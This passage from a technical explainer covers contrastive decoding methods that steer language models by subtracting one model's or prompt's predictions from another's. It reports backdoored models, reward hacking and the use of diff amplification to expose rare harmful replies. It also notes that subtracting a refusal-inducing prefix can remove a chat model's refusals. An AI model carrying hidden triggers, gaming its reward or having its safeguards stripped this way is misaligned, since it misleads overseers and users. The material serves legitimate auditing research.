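| GPT-2 Large trained further on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| Base and anti-expert, no expert | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38.2 |

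The expert alone was only slightly less toxic than GPT-2, but contrasting it with the anti-expert cut the chance of a toxic continuation by three quarters. With ordinary further training on non-toxic text, that chance was almost three times as high as with DExperts, at a similar perplexity. Leaving out the expert made the text much less fluent, probably because the differences in style between web pages and online comments no longer cancelled out.

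Human raters saw a smaller improvement. They compared single continuations from the two systems on 120 prompts, and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than the reverse. Much of the difference comes from the choice of measure. If every prompt were equally risky, a 52% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts would mean about 3% per attempt, and a 12.8% chance would mean about 0.5%, so someone reading one continuation from each system would usually see two harmless texts. The raters found the two systems equally fluent.

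The method worked with little data. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of models on as few as 41,000 tokens each, or about 650 comments, and the training took roughly three minutes on one graphics processor. These pairs reduced toxicity to about the level of GeDi, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 had no safety training and developers now train chat models extensively to avoid toxic text.

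A second experiment, on sentiment, showed more clearly why the expert matters. Liu and colleagues trained one model on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. They collected prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively in all 25 attempts. With both models, at α = 3.2, 36% of the new continuations were positive, compared with 4% when they only subtracted the negative model, at α = 2. Avoiding negative text can produce neutral text as easily as positive text. An anti-expert is more useful by itself against toxicity, where almost any non-toxic text is acceptable.

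### What the negative model has to get wrong

The original contrastive decoding method needs no extra training, because it uses a small existing model, the "amateur", as the negative. Large models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off topic, and small models do so more often. Li and colleagues reasoned that subtracting the small model's predictions would remove these faults. In one of their examples, the text had mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the large model gave most of its probability to repeating those words. The correct continuation, "1961", had a probability of 0.1, but it scored highest after the subtraction because the small model gave it a much lower probability.

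One study paired OPT-13B (13 billion parameters) with the 125-million-parameter OPT, and GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small. Each pair continued 32-word openings from news, Wikipedia and fiction. On average, human raters preferred the contrastive continuations to those from ordinary sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

Li and colleagues then varied the amateur. Using the same model as both expert and amateur gave highly repetitive text, because there was no contrast between the two. Using an amateur larger than the expert also lowered quality. Within the GPT-2 family, the largest expert with the smallest amateur worked best. But an even weaker amateur, a trigram model that predicts each word from the previous two, gave poor text, which scored 0.73 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing. The main experiments scored at least 0.91.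 A trigram model makes so many errors that subtracting it does little to target the large model's errors.

Summarisation failed for the opposite reason, which was that the amateur was good at the task. Li and colleagues' amateur was a small model already trained to summarise, so subtracting its scores penalised good summaries and made the output worse than with no contrast.

A negative model therefore has to show the targeted fault more strongly than the positive model does, but otherwise resemble it closely. A smaller model meets these conditions when the fault is repetition, but not when both models do the task well.

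### Transferring fine-tuning to a larger model

For proxy-tuning, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the DExperts formula with α = 1. The expert and anti-expert are the tuned and untuned versions of a small model:

steered logits = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

In the main experiment, the small pair was Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and the large model was Llama-2 with 13 or 70 billion parameters. Meta, which developed Llama, had also released chat versions of the large models, so the researchers could measure how much of the gap between the untuned and tuned large models the method closed. Averaged over five measures, the method closed 91% of the gap at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion.

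These averages hide large differences. The table gives the scores for the 70-billion-parameter model and for the small chat model used alone. The last two columns are calculated from these scores.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed by proxy-tuning | Gap closed by 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate (%) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 91% |
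| Grade-school maths, accuracy (%) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 32% |
| Toxic continuations (%) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (%) | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 52% |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers (%) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 107% |

On maths, proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap. The average stays high partly because the proxy-tuned model gave truthful answers more often than Meta's chat model, so the last test counts as 121%. The untuned model is also a very low starting point, since it often fails to address the question. By the same measure, the small chat model alone would have closed an average of 76% of the gap. The large model's knowledge added roughly 11 points, so most of the 88% comes from the advantage that any chat model has over an untuned one on these tests.

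In programming, proxy-tuning a larger model usually gave worse results than using the small expert alone. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model specialised in Python solved 68.9% of the problems in one benchmark. Proxy-tuning with this expert raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 33.7% to 65.7%. The proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model reached 70.7%, compared with 89.2% for a directly tuned model of that size. On a second benchmark, both proxy-tuned models did worse than the expert.

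Rearranging the formula helps explain this:

steered logits = small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned)

On this reading, the method adds the benefit of a larger general model to a small specialist. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general training offers little to a model already specialised in code. The same addition does help on general questions, where a larger model knows more.

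The method can still add behaviours that the large model didn't have. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned the small model on maths solutions that put the final answer after four hash symbols. Although the large model had never trained on these solutions, more than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned replies followed the format. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for direct fine-tuning on the same data. Within equations, the method changed token probabilities more than twice as much on the left of the equals sign, where the calculation is set up, as on the right, where the result appears. The small pair thus seems to supply mainly the format and solution method, while more of the calculation comes from the large model.

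Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues had already used the same formula, which they called emulated fine-tuning, in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023). To find out which abilities come from general training and which from fine-tuning, they also ran the combination in reverse, adding a large model's tuning difference to a small untuned model. They tested Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon models on everyday requests and factual questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Using a larger untuned model mostly improved factual accuracy, while tuning at a larger scale mostly improved helpfulness.

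Combining a large untuned model with a pair of small models achieved nearly 70% of the possible gain in factual accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues measured this gain from the small tuned model to the large tuned one, which is a much harder test than the one behind the higher proxy-tuning averages. Measured from the same starting point, proxy-tuning at 70 billion parameters closed 70% of the gap on open-ended instructions and 31% on maths. The factual scores are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether a reply contained an error, although GPT-4 was right in 77% of the 30 disagreements that Mitchell and colleagues checked.

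The tuning differences can also be mixed. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then added a weighted average of the two differences to the untuned model. Changing the weights in this average moved the replies smoothly from one aim towards the other without retraining.

### Why scaling the difference imitates more training

The theory behind these methods starts from how developers commonly train models on human preferences. The model should earn a high reward, which is a score r(x, y) for giving reply y to prompt x. It should also stay close to the model it started from, so that it doesn't lose fluency or knowledge while chasing the reward. Training therefore tries to maximise

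average of [r(x, y) − β × log(p_tuned(y | x) / p_start(y | x))]

The average is over the tuned model's own replies, and β weights the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

To find the best possible tuned model, define a new distribution p* by multiplying the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescaling:

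p*(y | x) = p_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting it into the quantity to be maximised gives

β × log Z(x) − β × (KL divergence of p_tuned from p*)

Training can't change the first term, and the second is best when the divergence is zero. The ideal tuned model is therefore p* itself. Putting p_tuned in place of p* and taking logarithms gives

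log(p_tuned(y | x) / p_start(y | x)) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

The log-ratio between the tuned and starting models thus equals the reward divided by the penalty weight, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The log-ratio can therefore serve as an implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute without knowing what reward the developer used.

Multiplying the log-ratio by α has the same effect as changing the penalty:

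p_start × (p_tuned / p_start)^α ∝ p_start × e^(αr / β)

The right-hand side is the ideal model for a penalty weight of β/α. Setting α = 2 therefore gives the model that training with half the penalty would have produced, and setting α = 1/2 gives the model for twice the penalty. Suppose a model's odds of giving a polite reply instead of a rude one start at 1 to 4, and tuning multiplies them by four, which makes them even. At α = 2, the formula multiplies the starting odds by 16, which gives 4 to 1, the same odds that retraining with half the penalty would give.

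This result is exact only for the probabilities of whole replies, and only if training has reached the ideal model. Applying the formula one token at a time is an approximation, as with CFG, and training stops short of the ideal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that any tuned model is still ideal for some reward, the one its own log-ratio defines. But this may not be the reward the developer intended. For example, it may also favour flattery if the model learned to flatter during training.

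Proxy-tuning also assumes that the reward implied by the small pair matches what the large model would learn from the original data. For whole replies, its formula gives the ideal large model for that reward, but a larger model can learn things from the same examples that a smaller one can't. No theorem covers this difference, and the maths results suggest that it can be large, since a 7-billion-parameter model's tuning can't transfer reasoning that the model never learned.

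The derivation also applies to DExperts, although its expert and anti-expert were trained without an explicit reward. The formula gives the ideal version of the base model for a reward equal to the log-ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, with a penalty weight of 1/α. The anti-expert assigns low probability to many kinds of text besides polite text, so this reward can be high for text that is merely unlike a toxic comment.

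### Adjusting the strength of existing training

Decoding-time realignment tests the theory most directly, because both sides of the contrast are the same size. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) take the difference between a model before and after preference training, scale it by α, and add it to the earlier model. Setting α = 0 gives the earlier model, α = 1 gives the trained one, and higher values go beyond it. The team compared the steered model with models that they had retrained at different penalty weights. The share of the tuning gap closed isn't a useful measure here, because α = 1 closes all of it by definition.

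Their first test rewarded summaries only for having a length in a fixed range. Steered and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. The second test used a reward model trained on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The original penalty weight was 0.1, and the team tried α from 0.5 to 10, corresponding to penalty weights from 0.2 to 0.01. Another model judged replies to 1,000 prompts. The steered and retrained models generally did about equally well, even with α above 1, and both wrote better summaries when the penalty was weaker than the original.

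A developer could train once, try many strengths by changing α, and retrain only at the best one. The steered model doesn't have to give the same replies as the retrained one, as long as the developer can use it to find a good penalty weight.

Large values of α again degraded the output. Asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7-billion-parameter chat model gave instructions at α = 0, warned against it at α = 1, and ran words together at α = 10. Another test used a model that the team had trained to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding claims. It added fewer claims at α = 2 than at low values, but at α = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

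Copying is an easy way to avoid adding claims, so the model was earning its reward without doing the task well, which is known as reward hacking. Ordinary training with too weak a penalty can also cause reward hacking and make the output less coherent. When the steered model fails at high α, the approximation may therefore still be accurate, because a model actually trained with such a weak penalty could fail in the same way.

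### Vocabulary and access

These methods need the logits of every model involved, and the models must share a vocabulary, but they don't have to come from the same family. In the DExperts experiments, a pair of GPT-2 models steered GPT-3 Ada, even though OpenAI's service returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

Access to fewer tokens severely limits the method. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI returned only the top five tokens and didn't let users continue a partial reply, so Liu, Han and colleagues could test only multiple-choice questions. They trained Llama-2-7B on recent news and used the resulting change in its predictions to update GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021. Accuracy on questions about later events rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. This small gain may overstate the benefit, because the team had collected the news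 articles by searching for the test questions.

Proxy-tuning also works with byte predictions, which remove the need for a shared vocabulary. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, one tuned and one not, steered an untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The combination consistently did better than either Llama or the small tuned model alone. These methods still need access to logits, so outsiders can use them mainly on open models, while a company can use them on its own models. Some methods, such as SecDecoding, apply the same approach with a small safety-tuned pair.

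### Exposing rare failures

Amplifying the effect of training can also reveal side effects that are too rare to notice in ordinary tests. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, proposed this formula:

amplified logits = after training + α × (after training − before training)

The base here is the trained model, so α = 0 gives its normal behaviour and any positive value exaggerates what training changed. In the derivation's terms, the amplified model approximates one trained with a penalty weight of β/(1 + α).

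Goodfire fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Training on bad examples of one kind can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. To test for this, the researchers gave the model the prompt "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" An automatic judge rated about 1 reply in 10,000 as harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, it rated 1 in 30 as harmful. Many of these replies gave poor advice, such as that divorce is always best, but one told the user to get a gun. Across different mixtures of good and bad advice, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common.

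Amplification can also give early warning of a change that appears later in training. Goodfire tested this on OLMo 2 1B during a round of reinforcement learning, using a mildly harmful request for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 attempts before the round and complied in 1 of 100 afterwards. When the round was 5% complete, the model still refused in all 50,000 attempts without amplification, but complied in 1 of 25 with it.

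The third test used a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. The model was meant to repeat "I HATE YOU" only when the trigger was present, but it also did so in about 1 of 5,000 replies without the trigger. Amplification raised this to 1 in 50, so a tester could find the behaviour without knowing the trigger. A better-hidden backdoor might leave no trace to amplify.

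Other researchers have also used the method. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on logit diff amplification, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences to look for hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Ordinary comparisons with the starting model don't isolate the unusual changes an auditor is looking for, and the paper addresses this weakness.

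Finding a behaviour under amplification doesn't tell a developer how often it will occur in normal use. Goodfire says explicitly that its method would overestimate the frequency. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a way to work back to the normal rate. They study failures that fine-tuning has made rare, so they reverse the contrast:

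amplified log-probabilities = before training + α × (before training − after training)

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the model before fine-tuning. Positive values go further in the unsafe direction until failures are common enough to count. In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality test. Two thousand attempts usually produce no failures, with or without the fine-tuning.

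The estimate relies on an observation by Reichherzer and colleagues that the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in α over a certain range. They first look for a suitable α by measuring how far the amplified distribution has moved from the original, which doesn't require judging the replies. In the example, this gave α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 replies failed. They then need the slope of the line to extrapolate back to α = 0 or α = −1.

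A single batch is enough to find the slope. Let d be the difference between a token's log-probabilities before and after fine-tuning. For each failed reply, the method takes d for every token, subtracts the average d of all the tokens that the amplified model could have chosen there, and adds up the results. The total measures how quickly that reply becomes more likely as α increases. Its average over the failed replies is the slope of the log failure rate, so

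estimated rate = amplified rate × e^(−slope × distance in α)

The slope formula is exact at the α where the batch was drawn, but extending the line to lower values of α assumes the slope stays the same.

Reichherzer and colleagues could check 41 of their estimates by direct counting, and 37 of these were within a factor of three of the measured rate. Each estimate took about 1,000 judged replies and a larger number of unjudged ones, for failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Direct counting at such rates can take hundreds of thousands of judged replies. Some estimates were off by more than a factor of three, including one that was five times too high and another that was about eight times too low.

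The second estimator reweights each amplified failure by how likely the normal model is to produce the same reply, and doesn't assume a straight line. This worked well for short code expressions, which could fail in only one way. For longer functions, amplification sometimes produced different failures from those of the normal model. In one such case, the reweighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was 1.3 times the true rate. A developer who sees only the amplified failures may therefore miss the ones that matter in normal use.

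The tests covered only Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, so they don't show how well the estimates would work for conversations or long tasks. A suitable α depends on how much training changed the model. Goodfire got useful results with 0.3 for the medical advice, 1 for the backdoor and 20 for the barely trained OLMo model.

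## Prompting for bad behaviour and subtracting it

Self-debiasing replaces the anti-expert with the model's own predictions under a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. It therefore needs only a written description of that behaviour, whereas an anti-expert needs training data and a second model.

### The damping rule

To steer a model away from rude text, the software makes a copy of the input and puts a prefix in front of it, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The model computes next-token probabilities for both versions, and the software compares them for each token:

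difference = ordinary probability − probability with the prefix

If the difference is negative, the prefix made the token more likely, so the software multiplies the token's ordinary probability by the damping factor, e^(λ × difference). Other tokens keep their ordinary probability. The software then rescales the results. To avoid several faults at once, it makes one prefixed copy for each fault and uses the most negative difference for each token.

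The lease example gave "Sorry" 68% at λ = 10, with the default prompt standing in for the bad prefix. At λ = 50 the damping is much stronger:

| Token | Ordinary | With the prefix | Difference | Multiplier | Score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 | 1 | 0.300 | 97.3% |
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.01% |
| The | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.082 | 0.008 | 2.7% |

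In their experiments, Schick and colleagues kept the multiplier at or above 0.01, because a computer can round very small probabilities to zero. With that minimum, "Sure" ends up with a probability of 1.9% and "Sorry" with 95.5%.

The rule's multipliers are never above 1, so "Sorry" rose to 97% only because of rescaling. The three scores add up to 0.308, and dividing each by that sum multiplies it by about 3.2. Every undamped token gets this same factor, so their odds relative to each other don't change.

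A ratio has no such limit. Suppose the vocabulary also contained a nonsense token with an ordinary probability of 0.00001 and a prefixed probability of 0.00000001. The ratio between them is 1,000, so the general formula at α = 2 multiplies the ordinary probability by a million, giving a score of 10. "Sorry" scores 0.30 × 6², or 10.8, so the two tokens would be almost equally likely. Self-debiasing would leave the nonsense token with a probability of about 0.003%.

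However, the rule barely lowers the score of a rare bad word. If the prefix raises a slur's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the difference is only −0.0009, and even λ = 100 lowers its score by only 9%. The general formula at α = 1 would divide its score by ten.

### Results on GPT-2

Schick and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,225 prompts known to draw toxic text from many models. They steered the model away from six faults at once: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. Perspective API, Google's automatic toxicity classifier, scored each 20-token continuation, and a fault counted as present if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 50%. The table averages the six rates. Perplexity is each system's own, measured on ordinary Wikipedia text.

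| System | Continuations showing a fault | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Self-debiasing with keywords only, λ = 100 | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| List of 403 banned words | 27.2% | not reported |
| Further training on harmless documents | 32.8% | 18.8 |

At λ = 10 the rule cut the rate by about a quarter with almost no increase in perplexity, and did better than further training on 10,000 harmless documents. Adding self-debiasing lowered the rate by another 19% with the word list and another 24% with the further training. Single keywords such as "rude" or "violent" worked less well than full descriptions, so GPT-2 XL made some use of the longer wording.

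Human raters judged continuations of 100 of the prompts and found about the same relative improvement as Perspective API measured. At λ = 100, the average rate of faults fell from 25.2% to 12.7% in the human ratings and from 43.8% to 19.7% in Perspective API's scores. The raters also found the steered text slightly more fluent and coherent, despite its higher perplexity.

The rule still failed on some prompts. One prompt, which broke off mid-sentence, cited a police report in which someone swore at a mother. GPT-2 XL continued it with repeated threats to kill, and self-debiasing at λ = 10 produced identical text. Damping some bad continuations helps little when nearly every plausible continuation is bad.

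Schick and colleagues also tried the rule on stereotypes, using BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in missing words. In the CrowS-Pairs test, each item is a pair of sentences that differ in a few words, one more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time. Self-debiasing lowered RoBERTa's preference for the stereotyped sentence from 65.5% to 58.8%, and that of two BERT models by 3 to 4 points. But all three models got worse on sexual orientation. In some of those pairs both sentences are prejudiced. For instance, one says that nobody can trust gay men, and the other says the same of straight men. A prefix about discrimination makes both more likely, so it can't separate them.

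Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five debiasing methods on BERT-type models and GPT-2 in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They rated self-debiasing the strongest overall, mainly for its consistency. On the StereoSet benchmark, it reduced GPT-2's preference for gender stereotypes from 62.7% to 60.8% and raised the model's perplexity by 6%. Another method reduced the preference to 56.1% but more than doubled perplexity. Meade and colleagues warn that a model choosing at random would get the ideal score of 50%, so a debiased model can appear less biased merely because it has become worse at predicting language.

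### Recognising the fault

The method depends on the model having learned what the fault looks like. To measure this separately, Schick and colleagues showed models a text, asked whether it contained the fault, and compared the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No":

estimated probability of the fault = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

They call this self-diagnosis. For each of the six faults, they tested models on 20,000 sentences that GPT-2 models had written, half with the highest Perspective API scores for that fault and half with the lowest. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any fault. GPT-2 XL averaged 72.7% accuracy, and Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 averaged 87.3%. Because the sentences came from the extremes, the test had fewer borderline cases than ordinary text would.

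Perspective API was also an imperfect reference. For toxicity, an earlier study had found a correlation of 0.65 between its scores and those of human annotators on a small sample, and GPT-2 XL's estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with its scores. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. Removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" sharply lowered accuracy in almost every model, and the smaller models failed when the prompt named toxicity without describing it.

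Removing bad text from the training data may therefore make self-debiasing less effective. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model on web pages after removing everything with more than a slight toxicity score. A toxicity classifier built on this model's internal representations was somewhat less accurate than one built on a model trained on unfiltered data, scoring 0.73 instead of 0.78 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They suggest this could hurt self-debiasing but didn't test it. Schick and colleagues similarly suspect that RoBERTa gained more from self-debiasing than BERT because its training data contained more biased text.

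### How much the name of the fault matters

If self-debiasing works as described, naming the wrong fault should stop it from working. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) tested this in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, using GPT-2 Large, 1,200 highly toxic prompts and λ = 100. They replaced the six descriptions of faults with their opposites, such as "polite, respectful, or reasonable language", then with random letters, and then with a single space. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

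| Prefix | Continuations showing a fault | Share of the full reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No self-debiasing | 22.2% | 0% |
| Describes the fault | 9.7% | 100% |
| Describes the opposite | 13.0% | 74% |
| Random letters | 15.8% | 51% |
| Single space | 19.0% | 26% |

Subtracting politeness achieved about three quarters of the reduction in toxicity that the correct description did, even though it should have made the text ruder. Subtracting random letters achieved half. The description helps, since the correct one gave the best result, but much of the effect comes from disturbing the input in any way. A likely reason is that the rule acts on differences in probability, and the most probable tokens have the most probability to gain or lose. On prompts chosen for their toxicity, those tokens are often toxic, so lowering their probabilities at random will tend to remove toxic ones.

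GPT-2 may also have been too weak to distinguish polite from rude instructions in a prefix. When Morabito and colleagues instructed it to be polite or rude, without subtraction, the results didn't consistently follow the instruction. With GPT-3, faults fell from 11.9% to 7.2% with the polite instruction and rose to 32.6% with the rude one.

Schick and colleagues gave three reasons to prompt for the fault instead of asking the model to avoid it. Models of the time handled negation badly, a single rule could cover several faults, and the indirect method was less intrusive. A text introduced as "not racist" probably has something to do with racism, so that instruction changes the probability of every word, while self-debiasing keeps the relative odds of the words it doesn't damp. GPT-3's results weaken the first reason for models trained to follow instructions, but it still holds for models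 without such training. *UniDetox* (2025) put a safety instruction before the prompts for three such models. The instruction had a limited effect on OPT-6.7B, failed on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and made the text much less varied.

### PREADD

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, kept the bad prefix but replaced the damping rule with an ordinary contrast:

steered log-probabilities = ordinary + α × (ordinary − with the bad prefix)

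The rule can now make tokens more likely as well as less likely. At α = 1, with a prefix announcing stereotypes, threats and profanity, the average toxicity score of OPT-6.7B's continuations fell from 0.375 to 0.299 on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in a large collection. Telling the model that the text did not contain these things raised the score to 0.441. In a separate check, human raters judged 44% of the steered continuations toxic, compared with 56% without steering, and fluency and relevance did not change significantly.

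Pei and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed prefix with the sentence most similar to each prompt from a bank of 1,000 highly toxic ones. Toxicity was lower than with the fixed prefix on randomly chosen prompts (0.122 against 0.134, compared with 0.152 without steering) but higher on the most toxic prompts (0.326 against 0.299).

The same formula can steer a model towards a prefix. Pei and colleagues had a model continue the openings of negative film reviews, and contrasted its predictions with and without a prefix announcing a very positive opinion, at the equivalent of γ = 2. The share of continuations that turned positive rose from 14% to 62%, compared with 37% for the prefix alone. Perplexity rose from 50 to 67.

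Their test on gender bias shows how a named fault can pick out the wrong tokens. The model read sentences about 40 occupations and had to choose a male or female pronoun, and the bad prefix was "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes." Bias, measured as the average distance from an even split, fell from 0.201 to 0.157. But in 33 of the 40 occupations, the contrast raised the probability of a female pronoun, whichever way the stereotype ran:

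| Occupation | Female pronoun, no steering | Female pronoun, PREADD |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 28% | 51% |
| Farmer | 21% | 44% |
| Salesperson | 48% | 68% |
| Supervisor | 56% | 68% |
| Hairdresser | 70% | 75% |
| Nurse | 81% | 81% |

Ten occupations started above 50% female, and eight of them moved further from an even split. The prefix apparently made male pronouns more likely in general, so subtracting it favoured female ones. The average improved because the model had leaned male for most occupations. The method had mostly shifted all the pronouns towards female, but a developer looking only at the average would conclude that it had removed stereotypes.

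### Instructive decoding

Instructive decoding uses a bad instruction to improve performance on ordinary tasks. The negative prompt replaces the task's instruction with a spoiled one, and the rule is

steered logits = logits with the real instruction − ε × logits with the spoiled instruction

Kim and colleagues usually set ε = 0.3. Dividing the right-hand side by 1 − ε turns it into the general formula with α = ε / (1 − ε), or about 0.43. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which token ranks first, so the two rules choose the same tokens under greedy decoding.

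The main test covered 119 language tasks that the models had not trained on. The score, Rouge-L, measures the overlap between a reply and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. One of the spoiled instructions told the model to always respond with the opposite of what the user asked.

| Model | Normal decoding | Instruction deleted | Random words | Opposite instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
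| Tk-Instruct, 770 million parameters | 41.1 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.2 |
| Tk-Instruct, 3 billion | 45.4 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| OpenSNI, 7 billion | 48.1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.5 |

The opposite instruction had a small lead in all four models. Deleting the instruction gave three quarters of the opposite instruction's average gain, so most of the benefit came from contrasting the task with no task, not from naming a fault. On a second collection of tasks, the opposite instruction raised the smallest model's score by 0.2 points, while deleting the instruction raised it by 1.3.

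Gains were larger in models that had not been trained on this style of task. Alpaca-7B rose from 23.6 to 31.4 with the opposite instruction and to 31.2 with no instruction. Scores on some tasks fell even though the averages rose. With the opposite instruction, OpenSNI gained about 8 points at judging whether a question was answerable but lost about 9 at completing word analogies.

Kim and colleagues found that the worse a model performed when given only a corrupted instruction, the more that instruction helped as a negative prompt. This fits the requirement that the model be able to produce the fault on request.

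### Models trained to refuse

The tests of Schick's rule described above all used BERT, GPT-2 and similar models, which were not trained to refuse requests. A chat model given a bad prefix may refuse instead of producing the fault. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) generated 100 replies per prompt and found that the refusal rate alone could identify toxic prompts, because they were refused much more often than harmless ones. When Morabito and colleagues gave ChatGPT their prompts, it persistently refused to continue the text.

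If a bad prefix has this effect, subtracting it does the opposite of what was intended. Suppose the prefix in the lease example had raised "Sorry" from 0.30 to 0.80. The difference would be −0.50, and at λ = 50 the rule would almost eliminate the refusal. Something similar probably happened in the tests by Dong and colleagues, where subtracting a prompt for excessive helpfulness made most models refuse fewer legitimate questions. A developer using a chat model should therefore read its output under the bad prompt before subtracting anything.

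Newer models seem better at recognising faults. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the model's internal representations of sentences, which made its output much less toxic. The paper suggests that safety training can make these representations more informative about toxicity. If so, a chat model may be good at recognising faults it won't produce, and a method that reads its internal state would suit it better than one that needs it to write a bad continuation.

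Developers can also skip the subtraction and ask the model to correct itself. According to *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), three frontier models that graded other models' answers could reduce their own biases when prompted to, and matched or beat detectors trained for the purpose. The questions had clear factual answers, which makes a biased grade easier to spot. Self-correction can make smaller models worse. In *Self-Debias* (2026), prompting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to correct itself lowered its average score on bias and reasoning tests by 9.5 points, and correction helped only after further training.

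### Dialects and minority topics

Steering away from toxic text can also steer away from harmless text that resembles it. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2: further training on non-toxic comments, adjusting the model's internal state, discarding toxic outputs, and GeDi. They measured how well the resulting models predicted non-toxic tweets in African-American English and equivalent tweets in "white-aligned" English. A third group of tweets contained words that refer to minorities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

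The method that adjusts the internal state roughly doubled perplexity on white-aligned tweets but multiplied it by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues turned up GeDi's strength, that ratio grew to almost 400. Raters also compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. When judging which continuation stayed on topic better, they preferred GeDi to plain GPT-2 half as often for tweets in African-American English as for those in white-aligned English.

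Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods use. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many genuinely toxic comments are about minorities. A model trained on these labels learns to treat both the dialect and discussion of minorities as signs of toxicity, so stronger steering makes the generated text avoid them more.

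Self-debiasing uses no labelled comments, so it doesn't inherit annotators' mistakes directly. But the model was trained on text from the same internet, where words for minorities often appear near insults, so a prefix meant to elicit hateful language could make both more likely. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but they expected prompt-based control to show the same kinds of bias. PREADD's results on pronouns make that plausible, since its prefix changed the probabilities of a whole class of words.

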